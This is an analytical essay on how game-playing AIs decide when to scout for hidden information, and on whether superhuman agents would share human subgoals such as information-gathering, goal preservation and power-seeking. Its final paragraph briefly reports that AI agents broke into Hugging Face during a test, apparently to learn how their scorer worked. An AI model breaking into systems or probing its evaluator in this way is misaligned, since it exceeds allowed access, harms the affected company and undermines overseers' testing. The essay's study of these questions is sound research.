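In Fog of War chess, players see the squares their pieces can legally move to, and they win by capturing the king. Nearly every move changes what the player can see, so players don't have to choose between scouting and playing. The number of positions that fit what a player has seen can go from hundreds to millions and back within a few moves.

Zhang and Sandholm (2025) present Obscuro, the first superhuman program for this game, in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*. Obscuro won 16 of 20 games against the top-ranked human and lost four. It won 97 of 100 games against other players.

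Obscuro keeps a list of every position that fits its observations. On each turn it samples up to a few hundred of them, builds a tree of possible continuations, and calculates an approximate equilibrium for that tree. The tree includes positions the opponent might think possible, so the program can also account for what its moves hide.

Useful information raises a move's score in the search without a separate reward for it. Suppose the enemy queen is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and each case needs a different defence. If White can't tell the cases apart on the next turn, the search must use one defence for both, and it will fail half the time. If White can first move a bishop to a square where it would see the queen, the search can use the right defence in each case. The bishop move then scores higher, provided White has time for it.

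Obscuro may scout less than a perfect player would, although it still beats the best human. At the end of each line, it uses Stockfish, an ordinary chess program, to evaluate the position. Stockfish evaluates positions as if both players could see the whole board, so its evaluation leaves out the value of information that becomes useful only after that point.

Zhang and Sandholm also tested Obscuro against a version that judged positions only by material and by how many squares each player could see, and Obscuro scored 81.9%. This doesn't fairly test whether a program should aim to see more squares, because the weaker version also lacked the rest of Stockfish's chess knowledge. A better test would add a small bonus for visible squares to Stockfish's evaluation and change nothing else. Obscuro's results show that a program can be superhuman at this game without such a bonus.

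Randomness helps a player keep its plans secret. Obscuro chooses at random among at most three moves, and only when its calculations suggest that this is safe. In another experiment, it scored 70.2% against a version with fewer restrictions on randomness. The extra randomness apparently hurt that version's play, perhaps because some of the additional moves were errors from an approximate calculation.

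### Where to look in Reconnaissance Blind Chess

In Reconnaissance Blind Chess, a player starts each turn by choosing a 3 × 3 area of the board and seeing every piece in it, then makes a move. Looking doesn't use up the move, so the player has no reason to skip it and only has to decide where to look.

A program could try to reduce its uncertainty as much as possible. If *N*(*o*) is the number of positions still possible after observation *o*, it would choose the area *z* that minimises

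Σ<sub>*o*</sub> Pr(*o* | *z*) · *N*(*o*)

Alternatively, it could try to improve its next move, and choose the area that maximises

Σ<sub>*o*</sub> Pr(*o* | *z*) · max<sub>*a*</sub> E[*u*(*a*) | *o*]

where *u*(*a*) is the payoff of move *a*. This area also has the highest value of information, because the payoff without looking is the same for every area.

The two rules can lead to different choices. Suppose 1,000 positions are possible. Looking at the left side of the board would leave about ten, but the player would make the same move whatever they saw there. Looking near their own king would leave 500, but would show whether the enemy queen is about to capture it, and so whether they need to defend. A player would look left under the first rule and near the king under the second.

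Real programs only roughly match these rules. *NaiveBot*, a simple program in *On the Complexity of Reconnaissance Blind Chess* (2018), looks at the area it has gone longest without seeing. It treats squares with its own pieces as freshly seen. This method keeps its picture of the board up to date, but ignores which moves it might make next.

*Deep Synoptic Monte Carlo Planning in Reconnaissance Blind Chess* (Clark, 2021) describes Penumbra, a program that is closer to the second rule. Penumbra uses the same search to choose where to look and where to move, while most other programs use separate methods. An area therefore scores well if looking there leads to better results. Because the search covers several turns, an area can score well even if the information isn't useful immediately. Penumbra won the official 2020 competition against 33 other programs.

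One of Penumbra's wins lasted eight turns. On the seventh, it looked at the area around the black king's starting square and then sent its queen towards the king. It hadn't checked the queen's whole path, and a pawn outside the area it looked at had just moved into the way. The queen captured the pawn and stopped there, then captured the king on the next turn.

Penumbra's tournament win supports choosing observations for their effect on play, but it doesn't show how much that method contributed, because Penumbra also had a neural network and models of particular opponents. Unlike Ataraxos and Obscuro, it studied its opponents' habits. The competition told each program whom it was facing, and Penumbra tried to exploit predictable rivals instead of playing an equilibrium, which made sense because many opponents were far from perfect.

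Reducing uncertainty can still be a good rule of thumb. In about 98,000 earlier games, Clark found that players tended to win less often when they faced more possible positions. But part of this pattern may have other causes. According to *Neural Network-based Information Set Weighting for Playing Reconnaissance Blind Chess* (2024), the number of possible positions grows when a player looks in unhelpful places, but also when players move erratically. A weak program might do both and lose for either reason. To compare the two rules properly, researchers would have to play two versions of the same program against each other, one using each rule.

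### Does scouting appear only where it changes decisions?

The designs of these programs fit the prediction. Ataraxos, Obscuro, Penumbra and the Generals.io program all play at a high level without a separate reward for seeing more. If they gather information, they do so because it tends to lead to better results. DeepNash keeping its 9 hidden fits the same account, since an opponent who learns more can make better decisions.

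The prediction also concerns how often players should scout, but there is almost no evidence on this. None of these studies reports how a program's scouting changes when information takes more resources to get or becomes less useful. Counting scouting trips could also be misleading. In the earlier StarCraft example with invented payoffs, most trips changed nothing, and when scouting took more resources, the opponent rushed more often but the player did not scout less.

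Generals.io would be a good place to test the prediction, because Straka and colleagues have released their simulator and training code, and the final program needed only seven days of training on four graphics processors. Researchers could hide the public scoreboard and train the program again. Without the scoreboard's totals, seeing the enemy directly should usually be worth more. If the new program explored no more than the old one, and its opponents didn't take more risks either, that would be evidence against the prediction.

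## Should superhuman agents be expected to share human subgoals?

A StarCraft or chess program has a known final goal because its designers trained it to win, but the final goals of superhuman agents in general may be unknown. Some researchers think many subgoals are predictable anyway, because they help with almost any final goal. Others stress that people can't foresee the actions of an agent that is better than they are at choosing actions.

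### Subgoals that help with almost anything

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called the first idea instrumental convergence. According to this thesis, some intermediate results would be useful for many final goals and in many situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. His examples are surviving, keeping one's final goals, thinking better, improving technology and acquiring resources. *Instrumental Convergence*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, a book about the dangers of superhuman AI, compares such subgoals to fuel stops, because drivers have many destinations but almost all of them have to refuel on the way.

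Bostrom expects agents to value many kinds of information because information improves decisions. He measures its value with the same formula as in the scouting examples, and a variation on one of them shows why agents with different goals might agree on that value. When a quarter of StarCraft opponents rush, free scouting raises a player's chance of winning from 50% to 65%, because the player can pick the better reply. Suppose another player wants to lose. Without scouting, this player also succeeds half the time. After scouting, they can pick the worse reply, expanding against a rush and defending against an economic opening, and lose 65% of their games. Scouting therefore raises both players' chances of success by 15 percentage points, even though their goals are opposite.

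Bostrom himself lists several exceptions. Information that will never change a decision has no value. Other information may take more time and effort to gather and store than it is worth, especially for an agent that can get reliable advice from someone else. His example of an organism that can manage with less information is the sea squirt larva, which swims around until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, then digests part of its own brain. An agent might also prefer not to know certain things. The usual formula for the value of information also assumes that other agents can't tell what the agent knows. If they can, they may react to it, as the leading firm did in the earlier example of two producers. That exception matters less in poker and StarCraft, because extra information never hurts a perfect player in a two-player zero-sum game.

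How much an agent checks can depend on what it gives up by checking. Bostrom describes an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could keep counting them to make sure. Each check is worth less than the last, but if the agent gives up nothing by checking, it has no reason to stop. A StarCraft player nearly always has a better use for a worker than checking again.

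Bostrom avoids the word "drive" for these subgoals because it suggests a feeling that pulls at the agent. He points out that most people have good reasons to file their tax returns, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. A human player may scout partly out of curiosity, or because not knowing makes them nervous, but a machine could scout just as often without such feelings.

He also says the thesis can predict that an agent will pursue a convergent subgoal but not which actions it will take, because it may find ways that don't occur to us. He expects agents to protect their final goals but to change their subgoals routinely as they learn more. He warns that when agents may face rivals of similar power, strategic considerations complicate the argument in ways nobody fully understands. Competitive games always involve such rivals. The equilibrium calculations for scouting partly fill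 this gap by showing how the value of scouting depends on the opponent's response.

### Predicting the result but not the moves

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky is the best-known advocate of an idea he calls Vingean uncertainty. It is named after Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer who once tried to write about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence. His editor rejected the story, saying that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it.

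The AI safety article *Vingean uncertainty*, on the site Arbital, uses the example of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict every move Deep Blue would make could play just as well by making the same moves. Its programmers were weaker players, so they could not have known its moves in advance. But they knew it would try to win and could expect it to beat most people.

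Someone can be surer of a game's result than of the moves that lead to it. Arbital explains this with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, an observer assigns a probability to every legal move, and RandomBlue then chooses at random using those probabilities. The observer has the same expectations about both programs' moves on any single turn, but should expect very different results from their games.

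Suppose the observer thinks there is a 5% chance that Deep Blue will give up its queen, and RandomBlue makes the same move at random with the same probability. If Deep Blue gives up its queen, the observer should conclude that it has probably seen something good and that its opponent is in more trouble than it seemed, whereas RandomBlue has probably just thrown its queen away. Over a game of 40 moves with a 5% chance each time, RandomBlue would make at least one such move 87% of the time. The observer's probabilities for single moves don't capture that Deep Blue chooses its moves for a reason. A person with unlimited computing power could work out where each move leads and would not need this distinction.

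Commentators who thought no human would play AlphaGo's move 37 should therefore have raised their estimate of AlphaGo's chances when they saw it. But this reasoning works only if the program is better than humans at the kind of position on the board. Someone who watched a superhuman Go program ignore a threat to a circular group might also assume it had seen something they had missed, when it was about to lose the group.

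The argument about Deep Blue also concerns predicting every move. A weaker player can predict many of a stronger player's moves, because many good moves are obvious or forced. Shin Jin-seo, for example, often chooses the move that a program recommends, yet he took two extra stones as a handicap against KataGo.

Tic-tac-toe is simple enough that people can learn perfect play, so no program can surprise them with a better move, as Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out. The same is true of a pawn ending that a player can calculate to the end. Outside such cases, a program can surprise a human even if it is weaker overall, because it may search possibilities that humans rarely consider.

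Arbital's most extreme case is a strategy that we would not recognise as good even if we saw it. Someone in the eleventh century who wanted to cool a house could have understood a plan to run river water over its surfaces, but not a drawing of an air conditioner, because they didn't know the physics that makes it work. They could still have predicted that people in later centuries would want cool houses in summer. Strategies are easier to predict in games because the rules are fixed. A StarCraft program can't invent a new unit to scout with, though it may use an existing one in a way nobody has tried.

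Vingean uncertainty is therefore compatible with instrumental convergence, and Arbital accepts both. If explorers found an alien machine full of metal pipes and superconducting cables, they could guess, without knowing its purpose, that it moved fluids and electricity efficiently. We may sometimes be more confident about an agent's intermediate aims than about its final goal, and more confident about both than about its next action.

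### How specific can a prediction be?

Whether anyone could have predicted scouting depends on how specifically they describe it. The table starts with a very general prediction about a StarCraft player and then makes it more specific.

| Prediction | What else has to be true |
|---|---|
| The player values information that would improve its decisions | The player chooses well by the standard of its own goals |
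| The player tries to find out whether an early attack is coming | Opponents sometimes attack early, and the best reply depends on it |
| The player looks at the enemy base in the first few minutes | The trip is worth its cost, and nothing cheaper reveals the plan |
| The player sends a worker at a fixed moment | No other unit does the job better, and a good player gains nothing by varying the timing |

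Each prediction also requires everything above it to hold, so the chance of being right falls quickly. If a forecaster gave each of the last three a 70% chance of holding if the previous one held, sending a worker at a fixed moment would have only a 34% chance. Several conditions in the table already fail for some strong players. Zerg players can send Overlords instead of workers, and players with a safe opening often skip the early scouting trip.

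The most general prediction, "learn what matters", has the opposite weakness because it is almost certainly true of a good player but rules out very little. A player who never scouts doesn't contradict it, since the information may not have been worth the resources needed to get it. To make a prediction that could turn out wrong, we have to add facts about the game, such as how many resources scouting takes and how many replies the player has. We know these facts for StarCraft, but we might not know them for a superhuman agent in an unfamiliar environment. Instrumental convergence would then give us little more than the general prediction in the top row.

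### Agents with random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory to test the convergence thesis and concludes that it contains some truth but is mostly false. Bostrom's definition combines the claim that having something would help an agent with the claim that the agent will probably pursue it, and Gallow begins by separating them. A billion dollars would help most people, but few try to make a billion, because the attempt would take up their lives and probably fail.

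Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, draws the same distinction and adds that agents usually have several goals. For example, he could use the money from a bank robbery, but he also cares about other people and the law. He also notes that wanting some of a thing doesn't mean wanting as much of it as possible, since nearly everyone wants money but very few people want to control the world. Likewise, a view of the whole map would help every StarCraft player, but we can't infer from this which players will use resources to scout, or how often.

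To find out what agents would pursue, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, about whose desires we know nothing. A function *D* gives each complete way the world could turn out, *W*, a number for how well it satisfies her desires. Sia chooses the act *A* with the highest value of

Σ<sub>*W*</sub> *D*(*W*) · *P*<sub>*A*</sub>(*W*)

where *P*<sub>*A*</sub>(*W*) is the probability she gives to *W* if she does *A*. Gallow treats *D* as random. Every world has the same average number, numbers above and below the average are equally likely, and learning the number for one world reveals nothing about the others. A description of a world includes what Sia did in it, so she may care about her own actions as well as their results.

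Under these assumptions, Sia is exactly as likely to prefer *A* to *B* as to prefer *B* to *A*, whatever the two acts are. That seems to leave nothing for instrumental convergence to predict. But with three or more acts, some can be more likely than others to be her favourite. If the random numbers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the value of an act has standard deviation

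σ · √(Σ<sub>*W*</sub> *P*<sub>*A*</sub>(*W*)²)

which is largest when Sia is certain what the act will lead to. Suppose she can choose one outcome for certain, another outcome for certain, or a gamble with equal chances of four further outcomes. The value of the gamble is an average of four random numbers, so it is seldom very high or very low. She picks each of the certain outcomes about 36% of the time and the gamble about 28%. Gallow also proves that every act keeps some chance. With three acts, none can have less than 25%.

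The first of three biases that survive in Gallow's analysis is that Sia leans towards acts that leave less to chance. He sees no reason why this should favour resources or technology, and it may even count against improving her own intelligence, because she can't foresee what she would choose once she was smarter.

Sia also leans towards keeping her desires. Suppose she will later choose between *a* and *b*, and a change of desires would make her choose *a*. If she keeps her desires, she will choose whichever she now prefers. There are three possible outcomes: *a* with her old desires, *b* with her old desires, and *a* with her new ones. If the values she now assigns to them come from the same distribution, an outcome with her old desires has the highest value two times out of three. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues against the more general idea that instrumental rationality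 requires agents to preserve their goals.

The remaining bias is towards acts that leave more choices for later. If Sia can take one of five prizes that come up on successive days, and knows in advance what they are, the first is her favourite only one time in five, so she lets it pass 80% of the time. Gallow warns against confusing this bias with a desire to survive. If surviving each round of Russian roulette gave Sia another choice, the same bias would make her more likely to play.

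Gallow doesn't apply his model to scouting, but it can be applied to a simple case. Suppose an opponent is equally likely to use either of two openings, Sia (the agent in the model) has two possible replies, and scouting is free. Without scouting, she has to use the same reply against both openings. With scouting, she can choose a reply for each. Suppose also that how much she desires each combination of opening, reply and whether she scouted is an independent draw from a normal distribution. The probability that she scouts is then about 58%. The extra choices make scouting more attractive, but her desires often happen to favor outcomes in which she didn't scout.

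But if she cares only about how things turn out, not whether she scouted, free scouting can never leave her worse off and often helps, as it did for both the player who wanted to win and the player who wanted to lose. So how far instrumental convergence holds for information depends heavily on whether we imagine agents with desires about results or with unrelated desires about every detail of what they do.

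Two readers of a draft that Gallow posted online raised related objections. One found it counterintuitive that he treats the worlds as independent even when they share features. An agent that likes paperclips will presumably like most worlds with a lot of paperclips, whether or not it scouted first. The other objected that none of Gallow's models includes an act like gaining resources or improving oneself, and suggested an environment with a million time steps in which an agent could do these things early and use its greater control later. This reader expected most random desires to favour doing so. Gallow replied that his results hold for every decision of the kind he defined. He said the suggested environment would produce two opposing biases, because gaining control early opens up more choices but also leaves more to chance, and he didn't know which would be stronger.

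*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) is more sympathetic to the thesis. Tarsney also assumes random desires, but only about final outcomes. He counts information as a form of power and finds that power is a convergent subgoal in a precise sense. This often doesn't help to predict behaviour, though, because many options can't be ranked by power without knowing what the agent wants. Free scouting is easy to rank in this framework because it doesn't hinder any goal. But when scouting uses up a worker, scouting and not scouting each allow something that the other doesn't, so their ranking depends on the goal and the odds. Tarsney thinks the thesis predicts more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, but a player facing an equal rarely has that chance.

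Gallow even has an example in which Sia, who wants only paperclips, gives some up to stay ignorant. Someone who has studied her program can predict her choices without error. If he predicted that she would hand over one paperclip at the second stage of the game, he has already given her 100. At the first stage, she can give up 90 to avoid learning what he predicted.

If Sia learns the prediction, she will keep her paperclip at the second stage, because handing it over can no longer be good news. The predictor foresaw this, so she ends up with nothing. If she doesn't learn it, she will hand the paperclip over, because doing so is a sign that she has the 100, and she ends up with 9. This assumes that Sia picks the act she would be happiest to learn she had chosen, and that she can't commit herself in advance. If she could commit to handing over the paperclip, she would keep the 90 and end up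 with 99. Gallow uses the example to explain different theories of choice, but it also illustrates Bostrom's exception for agents that others can see into.

### Do chess programs have goals outside the board?

*The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses the chess program Stockfish to explain goal-oriented behaviour. MIRI, which expects superhuman AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it soon, describes Stockfish as never giving up its goal of winning but changing its plans as soon as an opponent gets in the way. On this description, the final goal is predictable and the subgoals are temporary.

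*Chess bots do not have goals*, a post on an online forum, argues that a chess program only looks as if it is trying to win. The program doesn't do most of what a player who really wanted to win might do, such as protesting an opponent's illegal move, setting traps for weak players, or looking for more games. Many different goals would produce the same legal chess moves, and only a few of them would look like "trying to win" in other situations. Training on chess gives a program no reason to end up with one of those few.

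A MIRI employee who had worked on *The Problem* replied that the post read too much into the example, which was meant to answer people who think AI will never beat humans at thinking or never pursue a goal over a long time. The employee agreed that chess programs are safe, but said this is because they are narrow, not because they lack goals. A program whose only outputs are chess moves can't do much harm, and people can list those outputs in advance and check them. The post's author answered that what matters is how narrow the training is, since a language model could also learn to play chess without coming to want to win. The author also complained that *The Problem* uses "goal" some 80 times without defining it.

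Much of this disagreement is about what "goal" means. In the post, a system has a goal if a simple description predicts what it does. "Trying to win" predicts a chess program's moves very well, but it predicts the program's behavior outside the game very badly. Neither side claims that Stockfish would take any action outside its games in order to win.

Human grandmasters scout before a match by studying the opponent's earlier games. This would also help Stockfish, at least against weaker players with bad habits, but Stockfish doesn't do it because it has no way to find those games and nothing in its design rewards looking for them. Penumbra does exploit its opponents' habits in Reconnaissance Blind Chess, because its designer gave it models of them. Even when information would help an agent, the agent will scout for it only if it is able to, so predictions about its subgoals have to start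 from what it can do and how people trained it.

### Habits learned from people

An agent may share a human subgoal because it learned from humans. Bostrom calls this inheritance and includes it among his ways to predict a superintelligence. He was thinking of a computer emulation of a human brain, and he warned that copying errors or later improvements could change its motives. Language models learn from human writing instead, which contains a lot of advice to look before acting. AlphaStar's early scouting may also have come from the human games it copied.

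Inheritance can support much more specific predictions than convergence can. A language model trained on StarCraft guides might well send a worker across the map to scout in the first few minutes, because the guides recommend it. Its scouting would therefore provide little evidence about whether strong play requires scouting.

Training by reward can also lead an agent to pursue a useful subgoal for its own sake. Thorstad describes an experiment by Langosco di Langosco and colleagues (2022) in which an agent learned to open chests with keys. In environments with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. A program that learned to scout in training might similarly keep scouting in games where it no longer helps.

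Thorstad doubts that systems trained on a wide range of human text would make such a crude mistake. When he suggested to the language model GPT-4o that it collect keys without opening chests, it rejected the plan as counterproductive. But a model that can explain why something is a mistake may still make it. In one of the poker studies, some language models reasoned correctly that they should fold, but then raised.

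Researchers could test whether a language model scouts out of habit or because it needs the information by changing how useful the information is. They could tell the model what its opponent is building, or give it a strategy that works against anything the opponent might build, without changing the resources that scouting takes. If the model still scouted as often as before, it would probably be following a habit.

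Exploration is harder to avoid in ARC-AGI-3, a set of test environments that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. An agent gets no instructions and has to explore each environment to find out how it works. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* reports that humans can solve all of the environments, while the best AI model scored 0.50% around the time of release. By July, Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.16%, and in September the foundation reported a score of 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra with its standard software.

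These scores suggest that language models have become much better at learning from exploration when they have no alternative. They don't measure whether a model would explore when it could succeed without exploring, or whether it explores more than it needs to. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with different software, which included features OpenAI designed for managing the model's context. One possible reason is that the model could better keep track of what it had already seen and make use of it.

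Agents sometimes seek information that nobody asked them to find. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that the OpenAI agents that broke into the company Hugging Face during a test seemed mainly to be trying to learn how their scorer worked. Knowing this would help with almost any test, so their behaviour fits the idea of instrumental convergence. But students also try to find out how an examiner will mark them, so the agents could have picked up this behaviour from human text.
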